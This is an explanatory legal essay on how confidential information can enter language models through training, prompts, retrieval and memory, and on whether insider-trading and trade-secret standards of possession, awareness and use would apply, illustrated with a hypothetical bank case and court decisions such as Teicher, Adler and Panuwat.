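# What it would mean for a language model to possess and use confidential information

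## How confidential information reaches a language model

Confidential information is information that someone received under a duty not to disclose it or not to exploit it. Common examples are patient records, trade secrets, unpublished research and merger plans. All of these now reach language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, either when a developer trains a model on them or when someone supplies them while asking for help. If the model's answer later matches the secret, people ask whether the model "had" the information and whether it "used" it.

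Courts have dealt with similar questions about people for decades, especially in insider trading cases. In US law, insider trading is, roughly, buying or selling securities on the basis of material nonpublic information (MNPI), in breach of a duty of trust. MNPI is unpublished information that a reasonable investor would consider important. How the rules apply to AI is unsettled. Michael, Griswold and colleagues report in *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information*, a memorandum from the law firm Skadden, that no published case has yet addressed insider trading by or through an AI model. In *Artificial Insider*, Manabat (2026) found no statute written for such trading and no rule on it from the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

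### How a model learns and answers

A language model predicts text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates this with the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training, the model's guesses at the missing word are largely random. Training slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and the guesses improve over millions of sentences. The model actually predicts tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks.

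A model answers a question the same way. It takes in the prompt, which is all the text supplied to it, and produces a continuation one token at a time. Several continuations are usually plausible (she might have turned "right", "around" or "back"), and the choice among them is partly random, so the same question can produce different answers. A single answer is therefore weak evidence of what a model can or cannot say.

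When a language model answers, its information can come only from its weights and the prompt. Pretraining and fine-tuning change the weights, which ordinary answering leaves unchanged. Retrieval, stored memory and tools add text to the prompt.

### Routes into the weights

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns the patterns of language and basic facts about the world from an enormous collection of text. Much of this text comes from the public internet. OpenAI also trains on data from partner organizations and on material from its users, trainers and researchers. In its training notice, Anthropic lists "non-public datasets obtained from businesses", as well as conversations that users chose to share, conversations they sent as feedback, and conversations flagged for breaking the company's rules. A secret could enter through a dataset that the seller had no right to sell,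 or through an employee who pastes a work document into a personal chat with the training setting on. It could also come from an open web page. OpenAI does not intentionally collect from sources known to be behind paywalls or from the dark web, but an open page may give no sign that whoever posted it broke a promise of confidentiality.

After pretraining, developers refine the model using people's ratings of its answers. In the usual method, as Manabat explains, those ratings train a separate reward model that predicts which responses people prefer. Developers also fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, often for one field or one customer. Fine-tuning is the most direct way for a company's secrets to enter the weights, because the company may choose its contracts, memos or deal files as the examples.

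A trained model does not contain files of its training data that someone could open. OpenAI states that its models keep no copies of their training data, and Anthropic states that models "do not store text like a database". These are fair descriptions of the weights, but they do not rule out a model repeating a passage. OpenAI removes duplicate content from its training data to reduce that risk, and Anthropic gives much the same reason for its own deduplication. Neither precaution would make sense if models never repeated their training data. Memorization tests are needed to determine whether a particular model has retained a particular document.

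Information in the weights can last as long as the model does. A user who turns off Anthropic's training setting, or deletes a chat, keeps that chat out of future training. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, however, the data stays in training runs already in progress and in models already trained. Anthropic may also keep the chats themselves, in de-identified form, for up to five years if users have allowed them to be used for training. When it decides how long to keep training data in general, it considers how long it needs the data to investigate or explain a model's behavior. When customers fine-tune models through OpenAI's API, OpenAI keeps their training files until they delete them or set them to expire, but deleting a file does not retrain the model.

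A fine-tuned model's weights also have no per-user permissions, unlike a document system, which can show a file to one employee and withhold it from another. The model answers both employees from the same weights, so anyone allowed to use it can try to extract the information. Michael and colleagues therefore advise firms with an information barrier (rules and technical controls that keep information in one part of a firm from reaching another) to control who can use each model as well as what data it takes in.

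### Routes into the prompt

The simplest way is for a user to type the information or attach a file. The model can use it during that conversation, but its weights don't change unless the developer later trains on the exchange. Copies also remain outside the model. By default, OpenAI keeps API prompts and answers in abuse-detection logs for up to 30 days, and it may hold encrypted intermediate results from processing a prompt for up to 24 hours. It does not train on API data unless the customer opts in, and approved customers can have their content left out of the logs. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* sets a similar 30-day limit for API customers, but Anthropic may keep exchanges for up to two years if its systems flag them as breaking its usage policy, and saved chats in its workplace products remain until someone deletes them.

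Anthropic keeps prompts sent to its strongest models, and the models' answers, for at least 30 days so that automated systems can look for misuse that is visible only across many requests. The policy, *Covered Models*, applies to Claude Fable 5.2 and several related models. Eligible customers can get a temporary exemption.

Typing a secret into a prompt can itself be a disclosure, whatever the model does with it. Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, reached that conclusion about attorney-client privilege. Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had discussed his defense with the publicly available version of Claude, and his lawyers said that he had entered information he had learned from them. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges, and Judge Rakoff refused to protect them. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the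 company to collect users' inputs, train on them and disclose them to third parties, including regulators, so Heppner could not reasonably expect confidentiality. Sharing what his lawyers had told him ended any privilege in it, just as telling another outsider would have. The reasoning depends heavily on the terms of a public service, so a bank would have a better argument than Heppner if its contract with a developer promised secrecy, but not if an employee pasted a client's file into a personal account.

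Retrieval means fetching stored documents and adding them to the prompt when a user asks a question. Microsoft 365 Copilot, a workplace assistant, is a typical case. Microsoft builds an index of an organization's files in which a list of numbers represents each piece of text, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. When an employee asks a question, the software searches the index, adds the relevant passages to the question and sends both to the language model. The index covers the entire organization, but the software shows employees only results from files they already have permission to open. Microsoft does not use the indexed data to train the underlying models, so the information stays in the organization's own storage until someone deletes or excludes it.

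Permissions and filters sometimes fail to keep confidential information from a model. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a fault that customers first reported on January 21, 2026. Organizations had labeled emails as confidential and set a policy to stop Copilot Chat from processing them. A coding error let Copilot Chat process labeled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders anyway, and confidential material appeared in its responses. A confidentiality label is therefore better evidence that a firm meant to keep a document from the model than that the model never received it.

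An assistant with stored memory saves notes from one conversation and adds them to the prompt in later ones, so a detail that a user mentioned in spring can affect an answer in autumn. Deleting a ChatGPT conversation does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, according to OpenAI, and the same information may also survive in uploaded files or connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

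Tools are outside programs that the model can call, e.g. a search engine, a customer database or a trading system. The model writes a request, the program runs it, and the result goes into the prompt. If the request contains a secret, the tool's operator also gets a copy. OpenAI warns that data sent to third-party services falls under those services' retention policies, so the developer's 30-day limit does not apply to it.

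### Access, possession, awareness and use

Ordinary speech puts several different claims into the statement that someone "had inside information". Four of them need separate names:

- Access: the information reached the system. It was in the training data, in the prompt or in a store that the system could read.
- Possession: the model can state the information, or act on it, under some realistic condition.
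- Awareness: a legal standard under which knowing the information when acting is enough, whatever the motive.
- Use: the information made a difference to what the model said or did.

Suppose a law firm emails a memo about a secret takeover to Ana, an accountant. If she never opens it, she has only had access to the information. If she reads it and half forgets it, she still possesses the information, because a colleague's mention of the company would bring it back, but she might buy the company's shares without thinking of the memo. If she remembers the memo but buys the shares on the date and in the amount she had fixed a year earlier, she is aware of the information but hasn't used it. If the memo leads her to double the order, she has used it.

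The same gaps exist with software. A model may have processed a memo once in pretraining and retained nothing of it, or it may have retained a fact that no user's question ever brings out. Awareness is the hardest of the four to apply to a model, because lawmakers and judges developed the concept for people, and it is not obvious whose awareness should count when a program makes the recommendation.

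The outcome of a case can depend on what a prosecutor or regulator has to prove. US courts disagree on whether trading "on the basis of" information requires using it or only knowingly possessing it. Business Law Today's *Prosecuting Insider Trading in the AI Era* concludes that a use requirement helps an investor who traded with AI, while a knowing-possession requirement does not. Firms can also be penalized over how they control access to information. Gesmer's *AI, MNPI, and the SEC*, a law-firm article, recounts the SEC's case against Virtu Financial, a firm that executed trades for large institutions. In 2018 and 2019, Virtu's employees could reach detailed data on customers' orders through a shared login, although the company advertised strict information barriers. The SEC alleged that Virtu had failed to maintain reasonable policies for keeping its own traders away from the data, which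 did not depend on showing that a trader had profited from it. The settlement included a civil penalty of $2.5 million.

### Project Juniper

In a hypothetical case, a bank is advising one company on the secret purchase of another, under the code name Project Juniper. The merger file contains the target's name, the price and the planned announcement date. The bank's merger advisers use the same AI assistant as its asset-management arm, which invests clients' money. A portfolio manager who has never heard of Juniper asks the assistant which shares to buy. It recommends the target's, citing the company's solid earnings and low share price, which are both true and public.

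The setting is realistic enough. Manabat points to Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund and reports saving more than 20 percent of staff time each week on AI-assisted tasks. (The figure comes from a customer story on the website of Claude, the product in question, so it is better evidence of adoption than of productivity.)

In version A, the merger file is in the prompt because someone mistakenly attached it to the research pack that the manager uploaded. The model therefore had access to the full text when it produced the recommendation. It is unclear whether the file changed the recommendation, since the public reasons might have been sufficient.

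In version B, the file is in a retrieval index that both departments share. When AI agents put data from several active matters into one knowledge base, the model can retrieve confidential material across matters or infer connections between them, a danger Michael and colleagues call "cross-deal contamination." The assistant had access to the file, but the search may not have retrieved it for this question.

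In version C, the bank fine-tuned the model on the Juniper file along with hundreds of other deal documents. The prompt contains nothing confidential and the search fetched nothing. Gesmer asks whether a firm that relies on such a model is trading on MNPI even if no human reviewed the data, and identifies three obstacles to an answer. First, models do not record which training documents influenced an output. Second, patterns learned from a document can persist for months, and by then the information may be stale. Third, a model can sometimes reach a conclusion as valuable as the secret from public data alone. Because of this third obstacle, which also applies to versions A and B, a correct recommendation does not by itself prove that the assistant had the file.

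A judge would probably first ask what the people involved knew. Michael and colleagues expect the SEC to look to the employees and procedures around a model for evidence of a guilty state of mind: who approved the data sources, whether anyone knew they included MNPI, and whether a human reviewed the output. There is no insider trading to judge until the manager buys the shares, though the bank may already have broken the separate rules on safeguarding MNPI.

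The compliance officer can examine the trade later. The first question that Michael and colleagues suggest for firms is which nonpublic sources the tool can access. In version B, the answer alone may reveal a failed barrier, even if the search never returned the file.

In version A, an engineer could test whether the assistant would have recommended the same shares without the file by rerunning the request many times, with and without the file, and comparing the recommendations. This requires the exact prompt, and the developer may have deleted its copy after 30 days, in which case the test is possible only if the bank kept one.

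## What the law requires: possession, awareness or use

No federal statute in the United States expressly bans insider trading. Prosecutors and the SEC rely on Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, a general ban on deception in securities trading, and on Rule 10b-5, which the SEC wrote under it. A trader who stays silent deceives someone only if the trader had a duty to speak. Horwich, in *The Myriad Ways SEC Rule 10b5-1 Is Invalid*, describes two theories of where that duty comes from. Under the classical theory, company insiders owe a duty to shareholders and must publish what they know or refrain from trading. Under the misappropriation theory, people owe a duty to whoever entrusted them with the information, and they breach it by secretly trading on it. A banker who read the Juniper file and bought the target's shares would fall under the misappropriation theory, because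 the bank works for the buyer, not the target.

The government must also show that the information was nonpublic and material. For an uncertain event such as a merger, materiality depends on how likely the event is and how much it would matter, so information about a merger can be material while the merger is still doubtful. A fraud charge also requires that the trader acted with scienter, which the Supreme Court defines as an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. Lower courts also accept recklessness.

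Finally, the trade must be "on the basis of" the information. The phrase comes from court opinions and does not appear in Section 10(b). The Supreme Court has used it several times without having to decide what it means, because nobody in those cases disputed that the traders had used what they knew. Nelson, in *Scienter Potentia Est*, gives an example where the meaning matters. An employee plans to sell her company shares on Friday to pay for a house. Earlier that week, she learns that a competitor is about to buy the company, and she sells as planned. Whether she has broken the law depends on which federal appeals court covers the place where she is sued.

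### The split among the appeals courts

The most quoted argument for a possession standard is in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Teicher* (1993). Michael David, a lawyer at Paul Weiss, read the firm's list of new business and the librarian's notebooks to work out which companies its clients wanted to buy. He passed the names to Victor Teicher, who ran an investment firm that bet on takeovers, and to an analyst at the bank Drexel. On February 21, 1986, for example, David told Teicher that Dominion Textile would bid for Avondale Mills. Teicher ordered 20,000 Avondale shares that day but could get only 3,500. He bought more over the following days and made about $37,000 when Dominion announced its offer.

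The trial judge told the jury that the government did not have to prove the defendants traded because of the information, only that they traded "while knowingly in possession" of it. Teicher and his co-defendant Ross Frankel, a Drexel analyst, objected that this would let a jury convict someone who had traded only on public information. The Second Circuit gave several reasons for preferring the judge's standard. Section 10(b) covers deception "in connection with" a trade, a phrase that courts read loosely. Insiders already have a duty to disclose or abstain. A possession standard is also simple, and the court thought it matched how people think, because "material information can not lay idle in the human brain." Someone who knows a secret may trade on it, change the size of an order, go ahead with a plan that public news would otherwise have stopped, or do nothing.

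The judges then left the question open. They found that any error in the instruction was harmless, since no reasonable jury could believe that a takeover speculator had knowingly held such tips in bad faith and ignored them. The opinion did not hold that knowing possession is enough, although Business Law Today describes *Teicher* that way. The Second Circuit has since settled on that standard, however, and Nelson cites its 2008 decision in *United States v. Royer* as authority.

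The record in *Teicher* also contains an early version of a defense that AI makes easier. After the SEC called, Frankel rehearsed with his colleague reasons for buying American Brands shares. One was that they had done research to justify the purchase on the company's fundamentals. Business Law Today points out that someone with a tip can now ask an AI model for a detailed case for buying the stock and later present it as the reason for the trade. Ten years ago, an investor could have done something similar with Google searches, but the result would have been less polished. The assistant's reasons in Project Juniper, solid earnings and a low share price, would work well as this kind of defense.

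Five years after *Teicher*, the Eleventh Circuit chose a use standard in *SEC v. Adler* (1998). The case concerned Harvey Pegram, a founder and director of the electronics manufacturer Comptronix. At a board meeting on September 14, 1989, the directors discussed the likely loss of orders from the company's largest customer. Pegram sold 20,000 shares between September 19 and 26. The company announced the news on October 6, and the share price fell from $3.63 to $2.63 over two trading days. According to the SEC, Pegram had avoided losses of $17,625.

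Pegram replied that he had planned the sale before the meeting so that he could buy an eighteen-wheel truck for his son's business. His stockbroker swore that they had discussed selling 20,000 shares on September 1. Comptronix's general counsel had approved a sale in August, but an agreement with the underwriters had prevented Pegram from selling until mid-September. Pegram also kept about 850,000 shares.

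His sales three years later looked more suspicious. On November 16, 1992, the day after the board learned of accounting fraud at Comptronix, Pegram called the director Richard Adler in Taiwan for 72 seconds. He called his wife two minutes after dialing Adler, and at about 8:07 a.m. she ordered their broker to sell 50,000 shares. The couple eventually sold 150,000 shares and, by the SEC's figures, avoided losses of $2.3 million. They too could cite an earlier plan. They had decided that summer to diversify, a tax adviser had recommended selling in the fourth quarter, and a death in the family had delayed the sale.

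The Eleventh Circuit called the choice of standard "difficult and close". It chose the use standard because Section 10(b) is aimed at fraud, and because the Supreme Court had already rejected the idea that trading with better information than others is fraudulent in itself. The SEC's best argument was that use is hard to prove. The court responded that when an insider trades while possessing MNPI, a court infers that the insider used it, and the insider can then bring evidence that something else caused the trade. It reversed the rulings that had cleared Pegram and the other defendants, and sent the case back to the trial court.

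*United States v. Smith*, also decided in 1998, was a criminal case in the Ninth Circuit. Richard Smith was a sales executive at the software company PDA Engineering. According to Casebriefs' *United States v. Smith*, a summary for law students, he learned that future earnings would be poor and sold all 51,445 of his shares in June 1993. In July he sold another 35,000 shares short, selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. He had also left a colleague a voicemail saying that he was selling because he knew the price would drop once the company announced its earnings.

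The judges required proof of use and refused to adopt the inference from *Adler*, because a criminal jury may not presume an element of the crime. They did not think this would make prosecution too difficult. If someone who has never invested learns a secret and puts a large sum into risky options the next day, a jury can infer that the secret prompted the trade. The judges also approved an instruction that the information need only have been a significant factor in Smith's decision, and they upheld his conviction. A model that considered a merger file alongside legitimate public reasons for a trade could therefore still have used the file.

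Other appeals courts are spread between these positions. According to Nelson, the Seventh Circuit also presumes use from possession, while the First Circuit requires that the trader knew the information was material and nonpublic. The Eighth Circuit requires actual use.

### Can information lie idle in a model?

The remark about the human brain is a claim about psychology, and the Second Circuit cited no evidence for it. The claim is plausible for a takeover speculator who has just heard a tip, but less so in the case of Pegram's truck, if he had settled on the date and the number of shares before the board met. Whether it holds for a language model depends on where the information is.

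In version B of Project Juniper, the file can lie idle, because it plays no part in calculating the answer if the search does not return it. The Second Circuit contrasted information in the mind with a loaded weapon that "may stand ready but unused", and a document in an unsearched index is like the weapon.

In version A, the file is part of the prompt, so it enters into the calculation of the answer, but it may not change it. Or it might change only the wording or the number of shares the assistant suggests, which is the kind of subtle influence that worried the Second Circuit.

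Version C is the hardest. Fine-tuning on the Juniper file changed the model's weights, and the new weights affect every later answer, even answers about cooking, so in a limited sense the model always uses what it learned. But the changes may not preserve the target's name or the price in any form that could influence a recommendation. A person who had read the file and completely forgotten it would be in a similar position, and "knowing possession" would be an odd description of either.

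The Second Circuit also favored a possession standard because a trader's motives are hard to prove. Nobody can make a trader decide again without having heard the tip. In version A, rerunning the request without the file allows that comparison for the model, so this practical argument is weaker. It keeps most of its force in version C, where the comparison requires a second model trained without the file.

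### Rule 10b5-1 and plans made beforehand

The SEC tried to end the disagreement in August 2000 by adopting Rule 10b5-1. Under paragraph (b), a person trades "on the basis of" MNPI if that person "was aware of the material nonpublic information" when buying or selling. Nelson treats awareness and knowing possession as practically the same standard. The SEC reasoned, much as the court did in *Teicher*, that a trader who is aware of inside information will inevitably use it.

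The rule limits this with a defense for trades planned beforehand. Before becoming aware of the information, the trader must have signed a binding contract to trade, instructed someone else to trade, or adopted a written plan. The arrangement must fix the amount, price and date, contain a written formula, algorithm or computer program that determines them, or leave those decisions to someone else who is not aware of the information and whom the trader cannot influence. Since the SEC amended the rule in 2022, company directors and officers must also wait at least 90 days after adopting a plan before trading under it.

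Pegram would probably fail this test today, because a conversation with a stockbroker about an intended sale is neither a contract nor a written plan. The house buyer in Nelson's example had no written plan either. A program that sells 1,000 shares whenever the price passes $50 is clearly the kind of algorithm the SEC had in mind, but a language model that reads new documents each morning and decides what to sell is much more like a person using discretion. The defense becomes doubtful if one of those documents is a merger file.

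Horwich argues that much of the rule is invalid. Section 10(b) allows the SEC to prohibit the use of deceptive devices, and in his view awareness without use involves no such device. He also argues that the SEC had no authority to redefine a phrase that courts had coined, and that it could not limit defendants to the defenses it listed, especially in criminal cases, where the government bears the burden of proof. If a court agreed with him about the definition, the law would return to the split among the appeals courts.

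The point about exclusive defenses is strong, because limiting the defenses would punish people who could prove by other means that the information made no difference. The argument from Section 10(b) is less secure. The statute forbids using a deceptive device, and a defender of the rule could reply that the device is the trader's silence, which deceives people whatever the motive. Horwich also maintains that courts had consistently required use in misappropriation cases before the rule existed. But in *Teicher*, a misappropriation case, the trial judge told the jury that a causal link was unnecessary, although he defined misappropriation as taking and using information. The Eleventh Circuit had suggested that the SEC could adopt a possession standard by rule if the inference of use proved too weak.

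Courts have not treated the rule as settling the question. The Eleventh Circuit still applied *Adler* in 2016 without discussing the rule, and the Eighth Circuit required actual use in 2008 without citing it. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that judges must no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, and Business Law Today predicts that this will make them more willing to return to a use standard.

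A separate SEC rule, Rule 14e-3, could decide the Juniper case if the buyer plans a tender offer, which is a public offer to buy shares directly from the target's shareholders. The rule expressly adopts a knowing-possession standard for such offers, so the dispute about "on the basis of" does not arise.

### The European presumption

European Union law requires use of the information but presumes it, much as *Adler* does. The leading case is *Spector Photo Group*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in December 2009. Spector, a Belgian company, had bought its own shares in August 2003 for a staff stock-option program. It then published news about its results and business policy, and the share price rose. The Belgian regulator fined the company €80,000 and one of its directors €20,000. On appeal, a Brussels court asked the Court of Justice whether trading while holding inside information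 was enough for a violation, or whether the regulator had to show that the information had influenced the trade.

The Court of Justice held that an insider who trades in securities while holding inside information about them is presumed to have used it. The insider may rebut this presumption, and the court also limited it in light of the purpose of the ban on insider dealing, which is to stop people from taking unfair advantage of others. For example, a company that learns confidential facts about a takeover target during negotiations does not break the law merely by going ahead with its bid.

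The Market Abuse Regulation of 2014 kept this approach. It defines insider dealing as possessing inside information and using it to trade, and its preamble repeats the presumption. Changing or canceling an earlier order also counts as use, so the definition covers a trader who was going to buy anyway but doubles the order after learning inside information. The regulation protects trades that carry out an obligation that arose before the trader had the information. It also protects firms whose internal barriers kept the information from the people who decided to trade.

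A European trader can try to rebut the presumption with any relevant evidence, whereas Rule 10b5-1 recognizes only the defenses it lists. Nelson recommends that the US Supreme Court adopt a rebuttable presumption too. For AI, this would helpfully put the burden on the party that usually has the evidence, because a bank can rerun its own assistant with and without a file far more easily than a regulator can.

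### Trade secrets: wrongs before and after use

Insider trading law concerns a trade, but trade-secret law can apply before anyone uses the secret, because it treats acquiring, disclosing and using a secret as separate wrongs. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a company that obtains a rival's formula by theft or bribery breaks the law even if it never uses it. Someone who received the formula honestly, under a promise of secrecy, breaks the law by disclosing or using it without permission. The act does not prohibit working out the same formula independently.

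"Use" is also broader in law than in ordinary speech. The *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition*, an influential American summary of the law, counts relying on a secret to assist or speed up research as use, and a defendant cannot escape liability by modifying what it took. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 covers goods whose design, production or marketing benefits significantly from an unlawfully obtained secret, if the seller knew or should have known where the secret came from. On this reasoning, a company that trains a model on a competitor's secret test results has arguably used them by the time training ends. Whether the model ever repeats a result would affect how much harm was done more than whether the company had committed a wrong.

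Defendants still contest use, because it bears on motive and damages. Law360's *Quant Trader Denies Using Stolen Recipe At Code Theft Trial* covers one example, a November 2026 criminal trial in New York. The defendant, accused of stealing a former employer's trading code, told the jury that he had not used any secret recipe at his new venture. Denying use is not a complete defense, because the federal theft statute also covers copying trade secrets, or knowingly possessing stolen ones, with the intent to benefit someone other than the owner.

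Courts have sometimes treated knowledge as a sign of future use. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a PepsiCo manager named William Redmond had left for Quaker Oats, the maker of Gatorade. He knew PepsiCo's pricing and marketing plans for the coming year, but PepsiCo had no evidence that he had taken documents or revealed anything. The Seventh Circuit still upheld an order that kept him out of his new job for several months. It reasoned that, unless he had an "uncanny ability to compartmentalize information", he would rely on PepsiCo's plans when he made decisions about Gatorade.

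Lawyers call this the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, and it rests on the same premise as the remark in *Teicher*. The doctrine has since become less accepted. California courts reject it, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act does not let federal judges restrict a person's employment merely because of what that person knows.

The doctrine would lead to different results for different software designs. An assistant that retrieves files under each user's permissions compartmentalizes information, as long as the permissions work. A fine-tuned model has no such permissions on its weights, so PepsiCo's argument is stronger against the model than it was against Redmond. But a court would need some evidence that the model had retained the secret, whereas everyone accepted that Redmond remembered the plans.

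### Trading on what a secret implies

A secret about one company can also reveal something about another. Trading the second company's shares on that basis is called shadow trading, and the SEC brought its first such case against Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation. *Can Language Models Identify Shadow Trading Targets?* (Wilson, MacKay and colleagues, 2026) recounts that on August 18, 2016, Panuwat received an email from his chief executive indicating that Pfizer would probably buy Medivation soon. Seven minutes later, he bought options on the shares of Incyte, another cancer-drug company, which had no business relationship with Medivation. Incyte rose 7.7 percent when the deal became public, and Panuwat made about $107,000.

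A jury found Panuwat liable in April 2024, and the judge later imposed a penalty of $321,197. The trial court had accepted that news about Medivation was material to Incyte because the two companies were in the same small part of the drug market. The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading* notes that no federal appeals court has endorsed the theory. The Ninth Circuit heard Panuwat's appeal on June 11, 2026, and had not ruled by August.

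Much of the argument at that hearing was about duty. Medivation's policy barred employees from using its secrets to trade in "another publicly traded company", and mentioned competitors, customers, suppliers and partners. Akin Gump's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) reports that one judge called the SEC's reading of this policy a "stretch", while another doubted several of Panuwat's arguments. The firm thinks a new trial is the most Panuwat can expect.

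The theory assumes that an insider can tell beforehand which other companies a secret affects. Wilson and colleagues tested a version of this assumption with the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro and 30 takeovers announced between 2013 and 2023. For each takeover, they gave the model part of the target's annual report and asked it to name ten similar public companies. They then gave it the matching parts of those companies' reports and had it score how similar each company was to the target. They compared these scores with each company's abnormal return on the day of the announcement, which is its price change minus that of a fund tracking its industry.

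The scores did not predict the returns. Across 217 observations, the rank correlation was +0.07, where +1 means the most similar companies always gained most and 0 means no relationship. Random shuffling produced a correlation at least this strong 37 percent of the time. The average correlation per takeover was +0.05, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.08 to +0.18, which makes a strong relationship unlikely. In the Medivation case, the model ranked Incyte third, but the news media had covered the lawsuit since 2021, so the model may have connected the two companies from its training data.

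These results are weaker evidence against the SEC's theory than Wilson and colleagues suggest. The model had already picked every company in the comparison as similar to the target. The test therefore shows that ranking close peers is difficult, but it does not show whether close peers as a group gain more than unrelated companies. Announcements can also move a whole industry. When the bank BB&T agreed to merge with SunTrust, all the peer banks rose, regardless of their scores. The model worked from public filings and was never given confidential information, so the study does not show how an assistant with a confidential merger file would behave.

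A compliance officer would probably struggle to list every company affected by a deal. If a filter stopped the assistant from recommending Juniper's target, the same file could still lead it to recommend the target's closest rival. It would also be harder to prove that the assistant had used the file, since the answer would contain nothing from it.

Drawing conclusions from public facts remains lawful. Under the mosaic theory, an analyst may combine pieces of information into a valuable conclusion if none of them is MNPI on its own. Business Law Today warns that several prominent defendants have failed with this argument. The theory would protect the Juniper assistant if it based its recommendation only on published accounts, but not if it also used the merger file.

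### The standards applied to Project Juniper

The portfolio manager had never heard of Juniper, so the insider-trading standards apply only if the law counts what the assistant held as the knowledge of the manager or the bank. The table assumes that the law does, that the manager bought the target's shares, and that no trading plan or tender offer was involved. The trade-secret row also assumes that the merger file qualifies as a trade secret and that the client allowed the bank to use it only for advice on the deal.

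| Standard | Version A: file in the prompt | Version B: file in a shared index | Version C: file in the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing possession | Probably met, since the assistant had the full text when it answered | Met if the search returned the file; doubtful if the assistant could have found it but did not | Met only if tests show that the model retained the deal's facts |
| Awareness, Rule 10b5-1(b) | Probably met, even if the file changed nothing | Depends on whether the search returned the file before the recommendation | Unclear, even if the model retained the facts, because nothing in the prompt may have brought them out |
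| Use, presumed unless rebutted (*Adler* and EU law) | Presumed; the bank can answer by rerunning the request without the file | Presumed if the search returned the file; search records could rebut it | Presumed once someone proves retention; rebuttal may require a model trained without the file |
| Use, proved by the government (*Smith*) | The government must show that the file was a significant factor | Fails if the search did not return the file; otherwise the same as version A | Hardest to prove, since public facts could explain the same answer |
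| Trade-secret use | Met if the assistant relied on the file for the recommendation | Not met while the file stays unread, though sharing the index may be an unauthorized disclosure | Arguably met by the fine-tuning itself, whatever the model later recommends |

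## Whose knowledge counts when software makes the decision

A fraud charge requires scienter, meaning an intent to deceive or at least recklessness. Someone who reads the merger file and then buys shares may have it, but someone who follows an assistant's advice without knowing that the file exists does not. The portfolio manager who bought the target's shares had never heard of Project Juniper, so the charge depends on finding someone else with scienter.

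No court has had to decide whether a language model can have scienter, and courts may avoid the question for a long time. Rule 10b-5 applies to "any person," and the defendants in fraud cases are people and companies. As Michael and colleagues point out, the SEC can build a case on the people around the model without attributing intent to the model. The Ninth Circuit has apparently taken a similar view of hacking law. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), an AI agent cannot violate that law, but the person behind it might.

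### The people around the system

In the view of Michael and colleagues, a firm is at risk if its employees design, deploy or supervise a model, or set its permissions, while knowing that the model can use material nonpublic information in breach of a duty. The firm is equally at risk if those employees consciously avoid that knowledge by deliberately not confirming what they already suspect, because courts generally treat conscious avoidance as knowledge.

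In version A of Project Juniper, someone attached the merger file to the research pack by mistake, so attaching it does not show an intent to deceive. The case would be different if the manager had noticed a document called "Juniper: draft announcement" in the pack and decided not to open it.

In version B, the engineer who built the shared index is the obvious person to question. She may have known that it contained merger files and that portfolio managers could search it. But she did not buy any shares, and even if she knew a leak was possible, that does not mean she intended one. Recklessness would be easier to argue than intent, especially if a colleague had warned her.

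Version C makes it hardest to tell whether the model retained the deal, but it may offer the best evidence of what people knew. Someone chose the Juniper file as a training example, and someone gave the asset managers access to the trained model. Emails and approval forms could show what both of them knew.

### Adding up what a firm's parts know

Another approach, which lawyers call collective knowledge, is to treat the bank as knowing everything its employees know between them. The merger adviser knew about the deal, the manager knew about the purchase, and the engineer knew that both departments shared an index, so together they had all the facts.

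US courts resist combining employees' knowledge in this way, particularly in criminal cases. *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* (Peterson and Nolette, 2025) quotes a 2009 federal appeals court decision against Philip Morris, which held that corporate criminal liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees." Combining what several people know can give a full account of what happened, but it cannot create an intent that none of them had. It would also make information barriers pointless, because a bank that advises on mergers would be treated as knowing its clients' secrets whenever another department traded. Michael and colleagues describe a narrower rule, under which a firm is not automatically treated as knowing everything an employee knows, but may be responsible for knowledge that employees gain in relevant jobs, such as approving data sources or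 supervising trades.

A shared assistant weakens the objection about barriers, though the objection about intent remains. Among people, collective knowledge is a fiction because nobody considers all the facts together. In version A, however, the merger file and the manager's request were in the same prompt, and the model processed them together. The same is true of version B if the search returned the file. The barrier had already failed, so counting the facts together would not penalize a bank whose barrier worked.

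### The programmer's knowledge

A contract dispute in Singapore depended on who, if anyone, had the knowledge behind an automated trade. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software that its director Maxime Boonen had written almost alone. Boonen had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that the software could keep running if the exchange had too few orders to calculate a price. In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but did not update its own trading program, which stopped placing orders. The shortage of orders led the exchange's software to close the positions of two customers who had borrowed ether. It bought ether for them from B2C2 at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the 13 trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

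A court can set aside a contract if one side knew that the other was mistaken about a basic term. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until the next morning, so four of the five judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal looked at what its programmer, Boonen, had known. His program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so its behavior reflected his choices. The judges considered whether he had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he had meant to exploit that mistake. They concluded that he had mainly wanted to protect B2C2 against unexpected events, and they upheld its contract claim.

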